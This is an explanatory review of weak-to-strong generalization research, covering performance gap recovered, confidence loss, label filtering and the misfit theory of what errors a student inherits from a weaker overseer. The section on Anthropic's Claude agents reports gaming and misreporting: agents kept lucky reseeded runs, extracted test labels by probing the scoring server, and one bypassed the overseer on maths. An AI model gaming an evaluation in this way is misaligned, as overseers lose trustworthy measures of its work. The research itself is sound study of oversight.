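*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows why more refined data may not remove the remaining errors. In the pirate example, a model that is 97% sure of the intended style after five examples will answer in another style about 3% of the time, even if it refines a million answers from five examples each. A student trained on those answers learns the same mixture. Under the paper's assumptions, refinement and direct training on weak answers both leave an error that no amount of data removes.

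The paper also describes a procedure that could remove it in principle. The researchers collect many of the strong model's own answers, group them by concept, find the group that best matches the weak answers and train on that group. In an experiment with pirate talk, neither this procedure nor refinement reduced accuracy, but only this procedure taught the style fully. It requires that the strong model already produce some answers of the right kind and that these can be separated from the rest. That is fairly easy with pirate talk, but the researchers say it may not be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

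Mathematics is also a harder test of refinement, because the aim is to make the student more correct, not just to preserve what it knows. Both papers report results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The weak solutions came from the data for *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), in which researchers trained a weak model on correct solutions to half the questions and had it answer the other half. GPT-4o checked each student's reasoning and final answer against an answer key.

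Training GPT-3.5 Turbo directly on the weak solutions did not improve it, and often made it substantially worse. Training it on its own refined versions of those solutions made it better than the original model. Refined solutions also worked better than weak ones for GPT-4o-mini, but it improved only slightly over the original model. In the later paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved even more when trained on solutions written by GPT-4o.

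Somerstep and colleagues argue that beating the weak overseer isn't enough to show that its supervision helped, since the student may have been better than the overseer to begin with. Refinement did improve GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on GSM8K compared with the unchanged student. But the student wrote the refined solutions itself, so some of the gain may have come from practising on its own answers rather than from the weak ones. A comparison with answers that the student wrote without seeing any weak examples would help to separate the two.

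The gap between refined solutions and GPT-4o's may exist because refinement failed to bring out some of the student's ability, or because GPT-4o taught the student methods it didn't have. Better refinement could close the gap only in the first case.

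## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

Somerstep and colleagues had the student rewrite the weak answers because training it to copy them directly could make the student worse. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students to copy weak labels directly, across a much wider range of models and tasks. These students were usually more accurate than the models that labelled their training data.

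Each of these experiments has three training runs. The small overseer learns from correct answers to half of the training questions, and its answers to the other half are the weak labels on which the larger student trains. In the third run, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, and its score is the strong ceiling. The researchers test all three models on new questions and calculate the performance gap recovered:

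PGR = (student's score − overseer's score) / (strong ceiling − overseer's score)

If the overseer scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so PGR is 50%. PGR would be 100% for a student that did as well as one trained on correct answers, zero for one that copied its overseer perfectly, and negative for one that did worse than its overseer.

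PGR doesn't account for what the student could do before training. If the large model in this example scored 70% without any fine-tuning, its PGR would already be 33%. PGR also becomes unstable when the overseer's score is close to the ceiling. If those scores are 88% and 90%, one extra point in the student's score adds 50 points to its PGR.

### The results in 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that had not learned to follow instructions. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On the 22 language datasets, the models chose between two labels, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question was right or wrong. In chess, they read a game's moves so far and predicted the best next move. In reward modelling, they predicted which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI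 had collected to train ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak overseers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest overseers, sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

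On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its overseer performed at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Students beat their overseers in nearly every setting, but the weak labels didn't always help. In some chess runs with much weaker overseers, the student did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Its PGR could still be positive, because that only requires beating the overseer.

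Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to how developers train chatbots, and it gave the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They leave open why reward modelling did worse than the language tasks. One possible reason is that the "correct" label is whichever answer a person picked. That depends partly on the person's taste, which the student can't work out from its knowledge of the world. The researchers did not train a student against the reward model, so these results don't show how its errors would affect a chatbot's answers.

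One of two changes to the procedure that helped in particular settings was *bootstrapping*. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. In chess, plain training worked well when the two models were close in size but badly otherwise, so several small steps worked better than one big one. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

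In the other change, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred, and then trained it on the weak preferences. This raised PGR in reward modelling by about 10 to 20 points, even when they gave the strong ceiling the same initial training. Some of those conversations contained answers written by people or stronger models, so the student may also have gained some ability from them.

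### Letting the student disagree

Plain training pulls the student towards every label, including the wrong ones. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Training works by reducing a number called the *loss*, and their *confidence loss* is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. For a question x, f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes", f_w(x) is the probability the overseer gives, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α sets how much the student's rounded prediction counts. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have the most influence at the start.

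The two terms have the same effect as a single target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂(x). Suppose the overseer gives a proposed answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which rounds to f̂(x) = 1. Plain training would pull the student towards 30% and reverse its verdict. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its verdict and becomes slightly more confident.

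By the same arithmetic, the student would also keep its verdict if it were wrong and the overseer right. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its overseer. That seems to have been true of the large models on the language tasks. With the smallest overseer and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Small students did slightly worse with it than with plain training, and on some datasets it made little difference or hurt performance.

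The method also relies on half of the answers in these datasets being "yes", because the researchers set the rounding threshold to turn half of the student's predictions into 1. They say this is practical only for tasks with a few fixed options, which rules out writing a proof or a program.

### What the student took from the labels

On two-option questions, the overseer and student agree when both are right or both are wrong. A student that got everything right would therefore agree with its overseer exactly as often as the overseer was right. With plain training, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the overseer's accuracy, so the student must have shared some of its errors. This example with invented numbers for 100 questions shows how that can happen even when the student improves:

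| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 63 | 7 |
| Overseer wrong | 13 | 17 |

The overseer answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the student answers 76 correctly, and they agree on 80. The student corrects 13 of the overseer's errors but repeats the other 17, and it gets 7 questions wrong that the overseer got right.

Plain training on the overseer's labels must have caused at least some of the errors the student shared with the overseer. A misleading question can fool both models without any copying, but students trained with the confidence loss instead agreed with the overseer less, mainly on questions it had got wrong. Both versions of the student had the same pretraining and faced the same questions, so neither factor can explain the drop in agreement.

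The timing of the errors also suggests copying. In reward modelling, each student went through its training data only once, yet the accuracy of students much larger than their overseers often rose and then started to fall well before training ended. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

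With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every error and have a PGR of zero. The gains therefore depend on the student not fitting the labels too closely. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with the overseer's mistakes, even though they have more capacity to learn them, perhaps because large pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of small ones. The researchers' early experiments with artificial errors suggest that students do better when the errors are harder to imitate.

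Two further experiments suggest that much of the improvement came from elicitation. In the first, the researchers put five labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. With correct labels, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With weak labels, the largest students did as well as or better than they did after plain fine-tuning on such labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss usually did better still. Five examples can't teach a model much science, but they can show it what kind of answer the task requires. Fine-tuning on weak labels may work partly the same way, and researchers would need control runs to separate that effect from the effect of the information in the labels.

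The second experiment used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. The probe always learned from correct labels. The researchers averaged accuracy over some of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the original model | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels, no probe | 82% |

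Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the accuracy gap between a probe on the original model and full training on correct labels. The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the student's own answers after plain training on weak labels. So training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to extract from the student's activations, even where its stated answers were wrong. An overseer without correct labels couldn't train this probe, but the result suggests that the student contained more information about the right answers than its outputs showed.

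Even correct labels may not improve a model's answers to hard questions if they cover only easy ones. An overseer may label easy questions perfectly but be unable to label hard ones, so Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers to only the easy chess puzzles. The models' average accuracy improved, but on hard puzzles they did about the same as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

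### Two gaps in the analogy

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between a small model and a human overseer, and both matter for these results. One is *imitation saliency*, their term for how easily a model trained on human writing could copy human errors. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors may therefore not hold when the overseer is a person.

The other is *pretraining leakage*, the presence of human answers to similar questions in the text the models learned from. To test weak supervision without this advantage, the researchers used image models that had been pretrained without category labels. The overseer was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 58%), and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 42%). At least in this simple case, weak labels worked without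 leaked answers.

### Replications

In 2024, the open-source research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with public models. Qwen1.5 0.5B was the overseer and Llama 3 8B, about sixteen times as large, was the student. All the models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student beat its overseer on each of the other 21.

The team then tried to improve the training. They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result. They removed the 10% of weak labels that conflicted most with a probe's predictions, and they tried training only on questions the student was unsure about. None of these methods consistently helped. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the 2023 results, which showed little benefit for models of this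 size.

EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why the modifications failed, but they may also have failed because they were poor ways of bringing out the rest.

The group also offers a possible explanation for why students outperform their overseers. The weak labels fit the rule "say what the overseer would say" better than the rule "say what is true". But pretraining has already brought the student much closer to the second rule, so limited data may not move it to the first. This would also explain why accuracy drops when training goes on too long.

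*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a similar setup with 12 pairs of models to study how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from an overseer with 70%. It investigates complementary knowledge as the explanation, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks. The small overseer has already trained on correct answers for the task, while the student has not. The overseer's labels may therefore teach the student something new as well as elicit knowledge it already has.

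### Choosing which labels to use

If some weak labels do harm, one solution is to leave them out. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from November 2025, trains a classifier to estimate whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. These are the PGRs when GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense questions about a passage (CosmosQA):

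| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| Selective | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |

Selective training did best on all three, but it recovered only about 15% of the gap on BoolQ. The confidence loss, which encourages a student to rely on its own predictions, left the student less accurate on BoolQ than its much smaller overseer, GPT-2. With a better overseer, Qwen-1.8B, selective training recovered between 41% and 71% of the gap.

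The classifier learns from correct answers to a different set of questions, so the method still depends on ground truth. In the paper's six examples of the classifier's estimates, the three proposed answers with estimates of 99.6% are correct, and the three with estimates around 13% are wrong, such as "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The classifier may be partly recognising correct answers instead of predicting what the student knows, though six examples are weak evidence.

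A paper from June 2026 makes a stronger claim. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report that training on carefully chosen weak labels can match training on correct answers. Their *trust function* is a small network that reads the overseer's internal activations and estimates whether its label is right. It learns to do this from questions with known answers, then scores the overseer's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. In the table, Qwen3-0.6B was the overseer and Qwen3-14B the student. Each kind of training used the same number of examples:

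| Training | General knowledge | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.0% |
| Weak labels, unfiltered | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Weak labels, filtered | 87.1% | 44.1% |
| Correct answers | 87.0% | 39.9% |

The overseer scored 52.6% on general knowledge. By the PGR formula, the student would have a PGR of 78% with no training, 97% with unfiltered labels and 100% with filtered ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid crediting training with what the student could already do by measuring progress from the untrained student instead of from the overseer. On their measure, unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the benefit of training on correct answers, and filtered labels recovered 101%. Near-complete recovery on this measure is therefore stronger evidence that training on the overseer's labels helped than a PGR near 100% would be, though most of the gain came without filtering.

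The results also varied between models. Across eight pairings on general knowledge, training on filtered labels worked as well as training on correct answers in five, better in one and worse in two. In chess, it worked better in four pairings, as well in one and worse in three. When OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B on chess, the student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with correct answers.

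To find out why weak labels can be better than correct ones, the researchers kept the chess puzzles that the filter had chosen but replaced the overseer's moves with the official solutions. Qwen3-14B then scored 43.6%, almost as much as with the overseer's moves. The ordinary training on correct answers had used randomly chosen puzzles, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The filter preferred easier puzzles, but difficulty doesn't explain the result, because random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help this student.

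About 95% of the chess labels and about 98% of the general-knowledge labels that passed the filter were correct. This approach succeeds by removing nearly all of the overseer's errors before the student sees them, so its results provide little evidence about whether a student can overcome errors that remain. The trust function became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different task format, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. For a new kind of work, an overseer would probably have the fewest known answers for training the trust function.

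Filtering also made bootstrapping more effective. The researchers started with Qwen3-0.6B and used each chess student as the overseer for the next larger one. With filtering, Qwen3-14B reached 48.2% at the end of this chain, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model supervised it directly. Without filtering, the chain improved the score by only one point, from 38.1% to 39.1%.

### Unfamiliar data

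In most of these experiments, the overseer learned its task from the same kind of data it later labelled. People often have to judge less familiar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* imitates this with an overseer that learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student was less accurate than its overseer.

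The paper's proposed remedy uses several overseers. The student first trains on images that all the overseers label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each overseer as training continues. In most cases, it gave the most weight to the most accurate overseer, without having seen any correct labels. The method beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, according to the paper. It can't help much if every overseer makes the same mistake, because their agreement would make the mistake look reliable.

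### Claude agents on the same problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported much higher PGRs. The company had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The overseer was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

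Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, or 23%. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, the Claude agents reached 0.97. Anthropic then tried their best method on two tasks that the agents had not used to develop it:

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| Chat preferences, best human-tuned method | 0.23 |
| Chat preferences, best agent method | 0.97 |
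| Checking maths answers, same agent method | 0.94 |
| Checking code, same agent method | 0.47 |

The agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would work on new chat data. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a fuller account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test questions also helped them choose their methods. Some agents trained many versions of a student that differed only by chance and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out the correct labels for individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the PGR rose. On the maths task, one agent ignored the overseer and had the student pick the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. Anthropic disqualified the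 cheating it detected, but the results on maths and code are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents developed the method without using those tasks.

Some of the successful methods also relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One that reached a PGR of 0.93 searched the student's internal activations for a pattern that separated better answers from worse ones. It used the weak labels to decide which side of the pattern corresponded to better answers and to choose training examples. Such high PGRs are encouraging for elicitation, but they depend on the student already clearly distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

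Anthropic also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its commercial models. The model's score rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's post describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic tested a different method, which had reached 0.78 on the small models.

This method corrects weak labels by combining them with the student's own view. Suppose an overseer who is right 70% of the time prefers answer A, but the student gives B a 90% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is better is

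(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

so the method changes the label to B. If the student gave B only a 52% chance, the same calculation would give 32%, and the overseer's label would stand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that the second situation is close to what happened with Claude Sonnet 4. The untuned model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels.

Anthropic's post adds that the trial tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, and that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge. They asked it to choose A or B immediately and have not yet tried letting it reason first.

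## Which of the overseer's errors pass to the student

The student models that Burns and colleagues trained usually outperformed their overseers, so they can't have copied all of the overseers' errors. Several papers examine which errors a student will copy.

Suppose an overseer scores two answers that make the same argument in different words. Both deserve a 5, but she gives them 8 and 4. The student has learned to ignore wording, so it has to give both answers the same score, and 6 fits her scores best. Its mean squared error is 1, while hers is 5. The student improves on her because it couldn't reproduce the difference she mistakenly put between the two scores.

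A second overseer scores the same two answers 8 and 6. Her scores are also off by 3 and 1, so she is as accurate as the first overseer. But both her scores are too high, and the student copies most of that error.

| | First answer | Second answer | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| First overseer | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Her student | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Second overseer | 8 | 6 | 5 |
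| Her student | 7 | 7 | 4 |

### The misfit result

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. They keep the student's pretrained features fixed and train only its last layer, which outputs a weighted sum of those features.

Write the true scores for many answers as a list f and the overseer's scores as g. Her error is e = g − f. The lists of scores that the student can produce form a flat space, like a plane inside a room. Training on squared error finds the point s on the plane closest to g, which lies directly below it. This splits her error into two perpendicular parts:

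e = e_in + e_out

The first part lies within the plane, so the student can represent it. The second points straight out of the plane, so the student can't. If the student can also represent the truth, f lies on the plane too, and the closest point to g is

s = f + e_in

The student inherits e_in and filters out e_out. With ‖x‖² for the average squared value of a list, Pythagoras' theorem gives

overseer's error: ‖g − f‖² = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

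student's error: ‖s − f‖² = ‖e_in‖²

The first overseer's errors of +3 and −1 split into a part the student can represent, +1 and +1, and a part it can't, +2 and −2. The student learns only the first part, so its mean squared error is 1, while the overseer's is 1 + 4 = 5. The second overseer's mean squared error is also 5, but the part the student can represent accounts for 4 of it, so the student's is 4.

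The student's gain is therefore ‖e_out‖². Since g − s = e_out, this is also the average squared difference between the weak labels and the trained student's own scores, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*. Measuring the misfit doesn't require the true scores, so under these assumptions we can calculate exactly how much the student has improved from how much it still disagrees with its overseer after training.

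The space of possible students doesn't have to be flat. It is enough that it is *convex*, meaning that the average of any two possible students is also a possible student. In that case the gain is at least as large as the misfit. To see why, suppose the student moves a small fraction t of the way from s towards f. Its squared distance from g becomes

‖g − s‖² − 2t⟨g − s, f − s⟩ + t²‖f − s‖²

where the angle brackets mean the average product of two lists. Since s was already the closest possible point to g, this can't be smaller than ‖g − s‖², however small t is. So ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ can't be positive, and therefore

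‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖²

Charikar and colleagues also allow for a student that can only approximate the truth and is trained on a limited number of weak labels. These limits add error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows. In their experiments with artificial data and predictions of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit.

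Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, prove a similar guarantee for models that output probabilities. It requires an unusual training loss, reverse KL divergence, which puts most weight on the options to which the student assigns high probability. They also show that a student can't improve much on its overseer without disagreeing with it, but training on weak labels works by reducing that disagreement.

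*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why a student might be unable to fit an overseer's error: the student has richer features than the overseer, a penalty keeps the student simple, or training stops early. The paper adds that even a student of exactly the same kind as its overseer may fail to copy the overseer, because a limited number of labels doesn't determine everything the overseer would output.

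In theory, a student's error can be much smaller than its overseer's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simple kind of neural network in which the student's error can scale as the square of the overseer's. Ignoring constants, an overseer error of 0.1 would lead to a student error of 0.01. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

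### Choosing between overseers

Developers who choose the most accurate overseer may not get the most accurate student. In the example with two answers, an overseer who scores them 8 and 2 has an average squared error of 9, but her student gives both the correct score of 5. An overseer who scores both answers 6 has an average squared error of only 1, but her student also gives both a 6 and so has the same error.

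Combining the overseers' scores doesn't solve the problem if accuracy determines the weights. The most accurate mixture gives the first of these two overseers a weight of 10% and the second 90%. A student trained on that mixture has a squared error of 0.81, although it would have had no error if trained on the less accurate overseer alone.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out how to choose overseers for a given student. They drop the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Even perfect labels would then leave it with some error, which they call the floor. When training picks the closest point in a flat space, as above,

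student's error = floor + ‖e_in‖²

gain = ‖e_out‖² − floor

With a floor of 2, students that inherit errors of 1 and 4 have total errors of 3 and 6. Both overseers have an error of 5, so the first student improves on its overseer and the second does worse. Li and Cai give an example with these same totals. They prove that, if there are enough dimensions inside and outside the student's space, the sizes of the overseers' errors and how they relate to each other don't determine how much the student will inherit, which could be none, all or anything in between.

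Collecting more questions and more weak labels doesn't settle the matter either. In another of their examples, each question has three features, u, z and v, and each is +1 or −1 at random. The student can represent u and z but not v. One overseer gives the score 2u + z + v and the other gives −2u + z − v. The true score is either u/2 + v or its exact opposite. These are the average squared errors in each case:

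| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of overseer 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Overseer 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of overseer 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Overseer 1 is the better teacher in the first case and overseer 2 in the second. But the questions, weak labels and trained students are identical in both cases, so they can't show which case is real, however many there are. More generally, comparing overseers reveals how their errors differ but cannot reveal an error they all share.

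A few true labels can help a great deal. In this example, a single accurate one is enough to tell the two cases apart, because the two possible true scores always have opposite signs. More generally, choosing the best weights for m overseers requires estimating at most m − 1 quantities, even if the student has millions of features. With n randomly chosen true labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

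v² × (m − 1) / n

where v² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a true label. With five overseers, 100 labels and v² = 1, the bound is 0.04.

Random labels can still miss rare cases. If overseers make a particular error on one question in a thousand, 100 random labels have about a 90% chance of missing all such questions. Li and Cai show that missing rare cases can have serious consequences when the errors there are large.

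Li and Cai's results assume squared error and a *linear* student that is the same for every overseer. Linear means that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two students that each set would have produced. This is true when training a last layer on fixed features with fixed settings, but not in ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes the features. All their experiments use artificial data. In one, the rank correlation between overseers' accuracy and their value as teachers was 0.70 when their errors were unstructured, but only 0.34 when the errors had a strong structure. Li and Cai do not establish how often real overseers differ this much.

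### Surface cues and blind spots

Whether a student inherits an overseer's error depends on whether it can represent the error. Language models can easily represent features such as length, headings and a confident tone, so an overseer who judges by these features will tend to pass that habit on to the student.

Suppose an answer's true score is c, +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The overseer scores it c + s + 2q, where s is +1 for a polished answer and −1 for a plain one, and q is an unpredictable lapse of attention, also +1 or −1. The three are unrelated, so her average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A student that can represent correctness and polish but not her lapses learns c + s and has an average squared error of 1.

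This student has removed 80% of its overseer's error, and the rest is entirely her preference for polish. A polished wrong answer still gets the same score as a plain correct one, so a student trained against these scores would gain as much from polishing an answer as from correcting it, as in the reward models described earlier. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would see a large success and miss this problem.

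If the student couldn't recognise correct answers at all, it would learn only s. This could happen on problems that are hard for both the student and the overseer, where even perfect labels would not have taught the student to judge correctness.

A blind spot is also an error, though it is easy to overlook because nothing in the labels looks wrong. Suppose the true score is a + b, where a reflects obvious faults and b reflects hidden ones, and the overseer sees only a. Her error is −b. A student that can represent hidden faults can also represent this error, so it learns a and ignores b. Filtering out what the overseer wrongly added to her scores doesn't restore what she left out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same limit in its analysis of linear students. The student filters out much of the overseer's random noise, but to match an overseer with blind spots, it discards information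 it could have learned.

More labels from the same overseer don't correct systematic errors like these. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match a systematically wrong teacher can keep the error even with abundant data.

These linear models may be too pessimistic about large language models, because their last layer starts with no information about the task. A pretrained model may infer from a few labels that the overseer wants correct proofs, then use its own knowledge to look for faults she never marked. This is possible in Somerstep and colleagues' account, where the student infers a concept from examples. But the student could also infer that she wants proofs that look correct, which fits her labels better if she misses hidden faults.

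### When the cue usually matches the right answer

Overseers often rely on surface cues because they usually work. If most polished proofs in a textbook are correct, its readers may come to treat polish as evidence of correctness. Researchers call a cue a *spurious correlation* if it accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't make the answer right.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies this with images. In Waterbirds, one of its four datasets, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can often guess the type of bird from the background. Only 5% of the original training images break this pattern.

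Their theory tracks the share of unusual cases in three places: the data that trained the overseer (l), the data it labels for the student (u) and the test (t). In the simplest case, the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the overseer. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

overseer: p + D(t − l)²

student: 1 + D(u − l)²

The number p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the overseer's background features. D measures how strongly those features separate usual cases from unusual ones. The table uses p = 2, D = 20 and a test with equal numbers of usual and unusual cases:

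| Unusual cases in overseer's training | Unusual cases in student's data | Overseer's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

In the first three rows, when the overseer learned from unbalanced data, the student does best with data that is unbalanced in the same way, even though one might expect balanced data to help it ignore the background. In the last row, the mismatch between the overseer's data and the student's makes the student worse than its overseer.

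The overseer learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and its judgements are most reliable around the mix of backgrounds it trained on, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data. A student that doesn't share the overseer's background features learns the overseer's average judgement over the student's own data. If that data has a different mix of backgrounds, the student learns from less reliable judgements.

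Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with real images, using pretrained image models in which they trained only the final classifier. When the overseer had trained on balanced data, students improved on it more as the students' data became more balanced. When the overseer had trained on the original unbalanced data, students with equally unbalanced data still improved on it, but the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced.

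The researchers tried to reduce the damage from a mismatch by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with the weak labels less. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the hardest group of images rose by 21% relative to ordinary training on weak labels. When the overseer's training data was unbalanced and the student's was balanced, selecting confident examples also removed many unusual cases, which made the two datasets more alike.

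In this theory, both models could represent the right answer perfectly, and the overseer went wrong only because it had too little data. An overseer that prefers polish no matter how much data it has is a harder case. The results also concern backgrounds in photographs, so applying them to polished writing is a guess. If they apply there, filling the student's data with polished wrong answers won't help much unless the overseer has also learned to judge such answers.

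### What pretraining contributes

The floor in Li and Cai's formula depends on what the student can represent, which for a language model depends mostly on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers kept each copy fixed and trained a linear layer on top, as in the misfit result. The overseers were models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless.

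The earliest copies of the student, roughly the first 15 with Pythia, could not beat their overseers. Later copies did, and accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. The training on weak labels was the same throughout, so the improvement must have come from the features the student had acquired in pretraining.

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on the copies to measure how easily the right answers could be read from the models' activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy and predicted success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress. Such a strong link isn't very surprising, because the students were themselves linear layers on the same activations. It still supports the idea that a student benefits from weak labels when it already represents the relevant distinction.

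Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for students to beat their overseers, but acknowledge that students can do so without it in some theoretical settings. Their claim is about language models in practice, and their tests with such models covered only preferences between answers. They suggest testing mathematical reasoning and code next.

### Can a more able student copy every error?

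A serious objection is that pretraining may also make the overseer's errors easier to represent, so weak supervision could become less effective as students become more able. In the misfit result, the student improves only because some errors lie outside what it can represent. A more able student can represent more. If it could represent every error, e_out would be zero, and with enough labels the student would reproduce its overseer exactly.

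Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger students copying fewer of their overseers' errors. Both claims can be true, because a student may be able to represent an error without learning it quickly. With limited data, the truth may have been easier for the larger students to learn than a small model's mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how much speed matters. Suppose the student starts out predicting zero for everything. The true scores have an average squared size of 1, and the overseer's error is unrelated to them and has an average squared size of 0.25. Each training step closes 10% of the student's remaining distance from the truth. In one case it also learns 1% of the overseer's remaining error per step, and in the other it learns 10%. These are the student's squared errors:

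| Training steps | Overseer's error learned slowly (1%) | Overseer's error learned quickly (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

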